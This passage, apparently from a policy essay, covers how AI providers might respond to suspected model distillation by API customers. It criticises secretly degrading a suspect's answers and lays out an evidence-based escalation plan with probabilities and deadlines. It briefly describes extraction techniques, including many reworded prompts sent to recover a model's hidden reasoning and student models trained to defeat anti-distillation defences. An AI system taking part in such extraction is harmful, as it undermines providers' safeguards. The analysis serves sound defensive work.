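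These defences may not work for long against a determined extractor. *The Distillation Game* (2026) concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop and recommends testing defences against student models that adapt to them. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student is trained further with reinforcement learning.

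Honest customers have no such remedy, because they don't know anything is wrong. Suppose an evaluation team compares two models that would normally score 84% and 82%. The first model's provider suspects the team and secretly alters a quarter of its answers, which halves the accuracy of that quarter. The first model scores 73.5%, and the team publishes the wrong winner. A sociologist studying bias could likewise end up measuring the effects of the provider's alterations instead of the model's own bias.

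These mistakes would also be hard to discover. At the 31% precision of the earlier example, more than two-thirds of the accounts getting worse answers would belong to honest customers. Few of these customers would appeal a penalty they couldn't see, so the provider might conclude that its detector was working well. When somebody uncovered the practice, the provider couldn't restore months of research or confidently tell other customers that their answers had been sound.

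Providers have said little about how they respond short of a ban. In February, Anthropic announced that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". These safeguards could openly withhold the model's reasoning or secretly change its answers. The US agencies advise warning safety researchers and outside evaluators about concealed changes, but that would not help other legitimate customers, such as an insurer.

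A provider that wants to alter outputs should do it for every customer and say so. Evaluations would then measure the product that people buy. Secretly worsening a suspect's answers could be justified when the evidence would already support a ban, but the provider could then ban the account instead.

### An escalation plan for one large customer

Suppose an API customer sells accounting software, and losing its business would cost the provider $2 million. Its product sends 200,000 requests a day through one key. The company then creates a second key, labelled "research", and uses it to send 60,000 requests a day for worked solutions to programming problems. A detector flags the account, and the chance that the company is extracting the provider's model is 31%.

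With the costs assumed for a customer of this size in the last section, a restriction makes sense above about 14% and a ban only above about 91%. The provider could proceed as follows:

| Step | Evidence needed | What the provider does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the traffic | An alarm | Reads a random sample and looks for a leaked key | One working day |
| Ask, and slow one key | Requests the reviewer can't explain, and a probability above 14% | Caps the research key at 10,000 requests a day and asks what it is for | Five working days for the customer to reply |
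| Check the reply | A specific explanation | Compares it with the provider's own records | Two working days |
| Suspend one key | A reply that the records contradict, or silence after a reminder and a phone call | Stops the research key and asks for test code and details of where the answers go | Ten working days for the customer to reply |
| Close the account | A probability above 91%, and the agreement of a second reviewer | Closes the research key for good and gives notice on the product's key | 30 days' notice, with an appeal to a third reviewer |

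The cap doesn't affect the accounting product. If the company is extracting, it gets 70,000 answers instead of 420,000 during the week it has to reply. If it's honest, its research takes longer.

The company might reply that it is developing a coding assistant and runs the same 2,000 problems 30 times a day. The provider can confirm the repetition from its records, and the company can show test code written before the alarm. Under the percentages assumed earlier for such code, the probability of extraction falls to about 4%. The provider should then lift the cap the same day and record the explanation, so that the same test doesn't set off another investigation.

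But suppose the records show 400,000 different problems in a week, which contradicts the customer's reply. An honest customer can also give a wrong reply, if the person answering the email doesn't know what the engineers are doing. If 40% of extractors and 4% of honest customers give a reply that the records contradict, the odds of extraction rise tenfold and the probability reaches about 82%. That is enough to suspend the research key but not to close the account.

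The provider would need much stronger evidence for a ban, such as the same problems arriving from new accounts registered to companies that don't exist. A thief who had stolen the research key might do that too, so the reviewer would also need evidence linking those accounts to the company, such as payments from its bank account. During the 30 days' notice, the provider can keep checking that the product's key is still sending accounting questions, and close that key early if it isn't.

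A reviewer may skip steps when waiting would do serious harm. If someone is using the research key to send hundreds of differently worded prompts to recover hidden reasoning, the provider should suspend the key at once and ask the customer about it afterwards. The provider still has no reason to cut off the accounting product that day.

The provider's deadlines should be binding too. If nobody has checked the company's reply within two working days, the cap should end automatically, and the reviewer should need new evidence to reimpose it.
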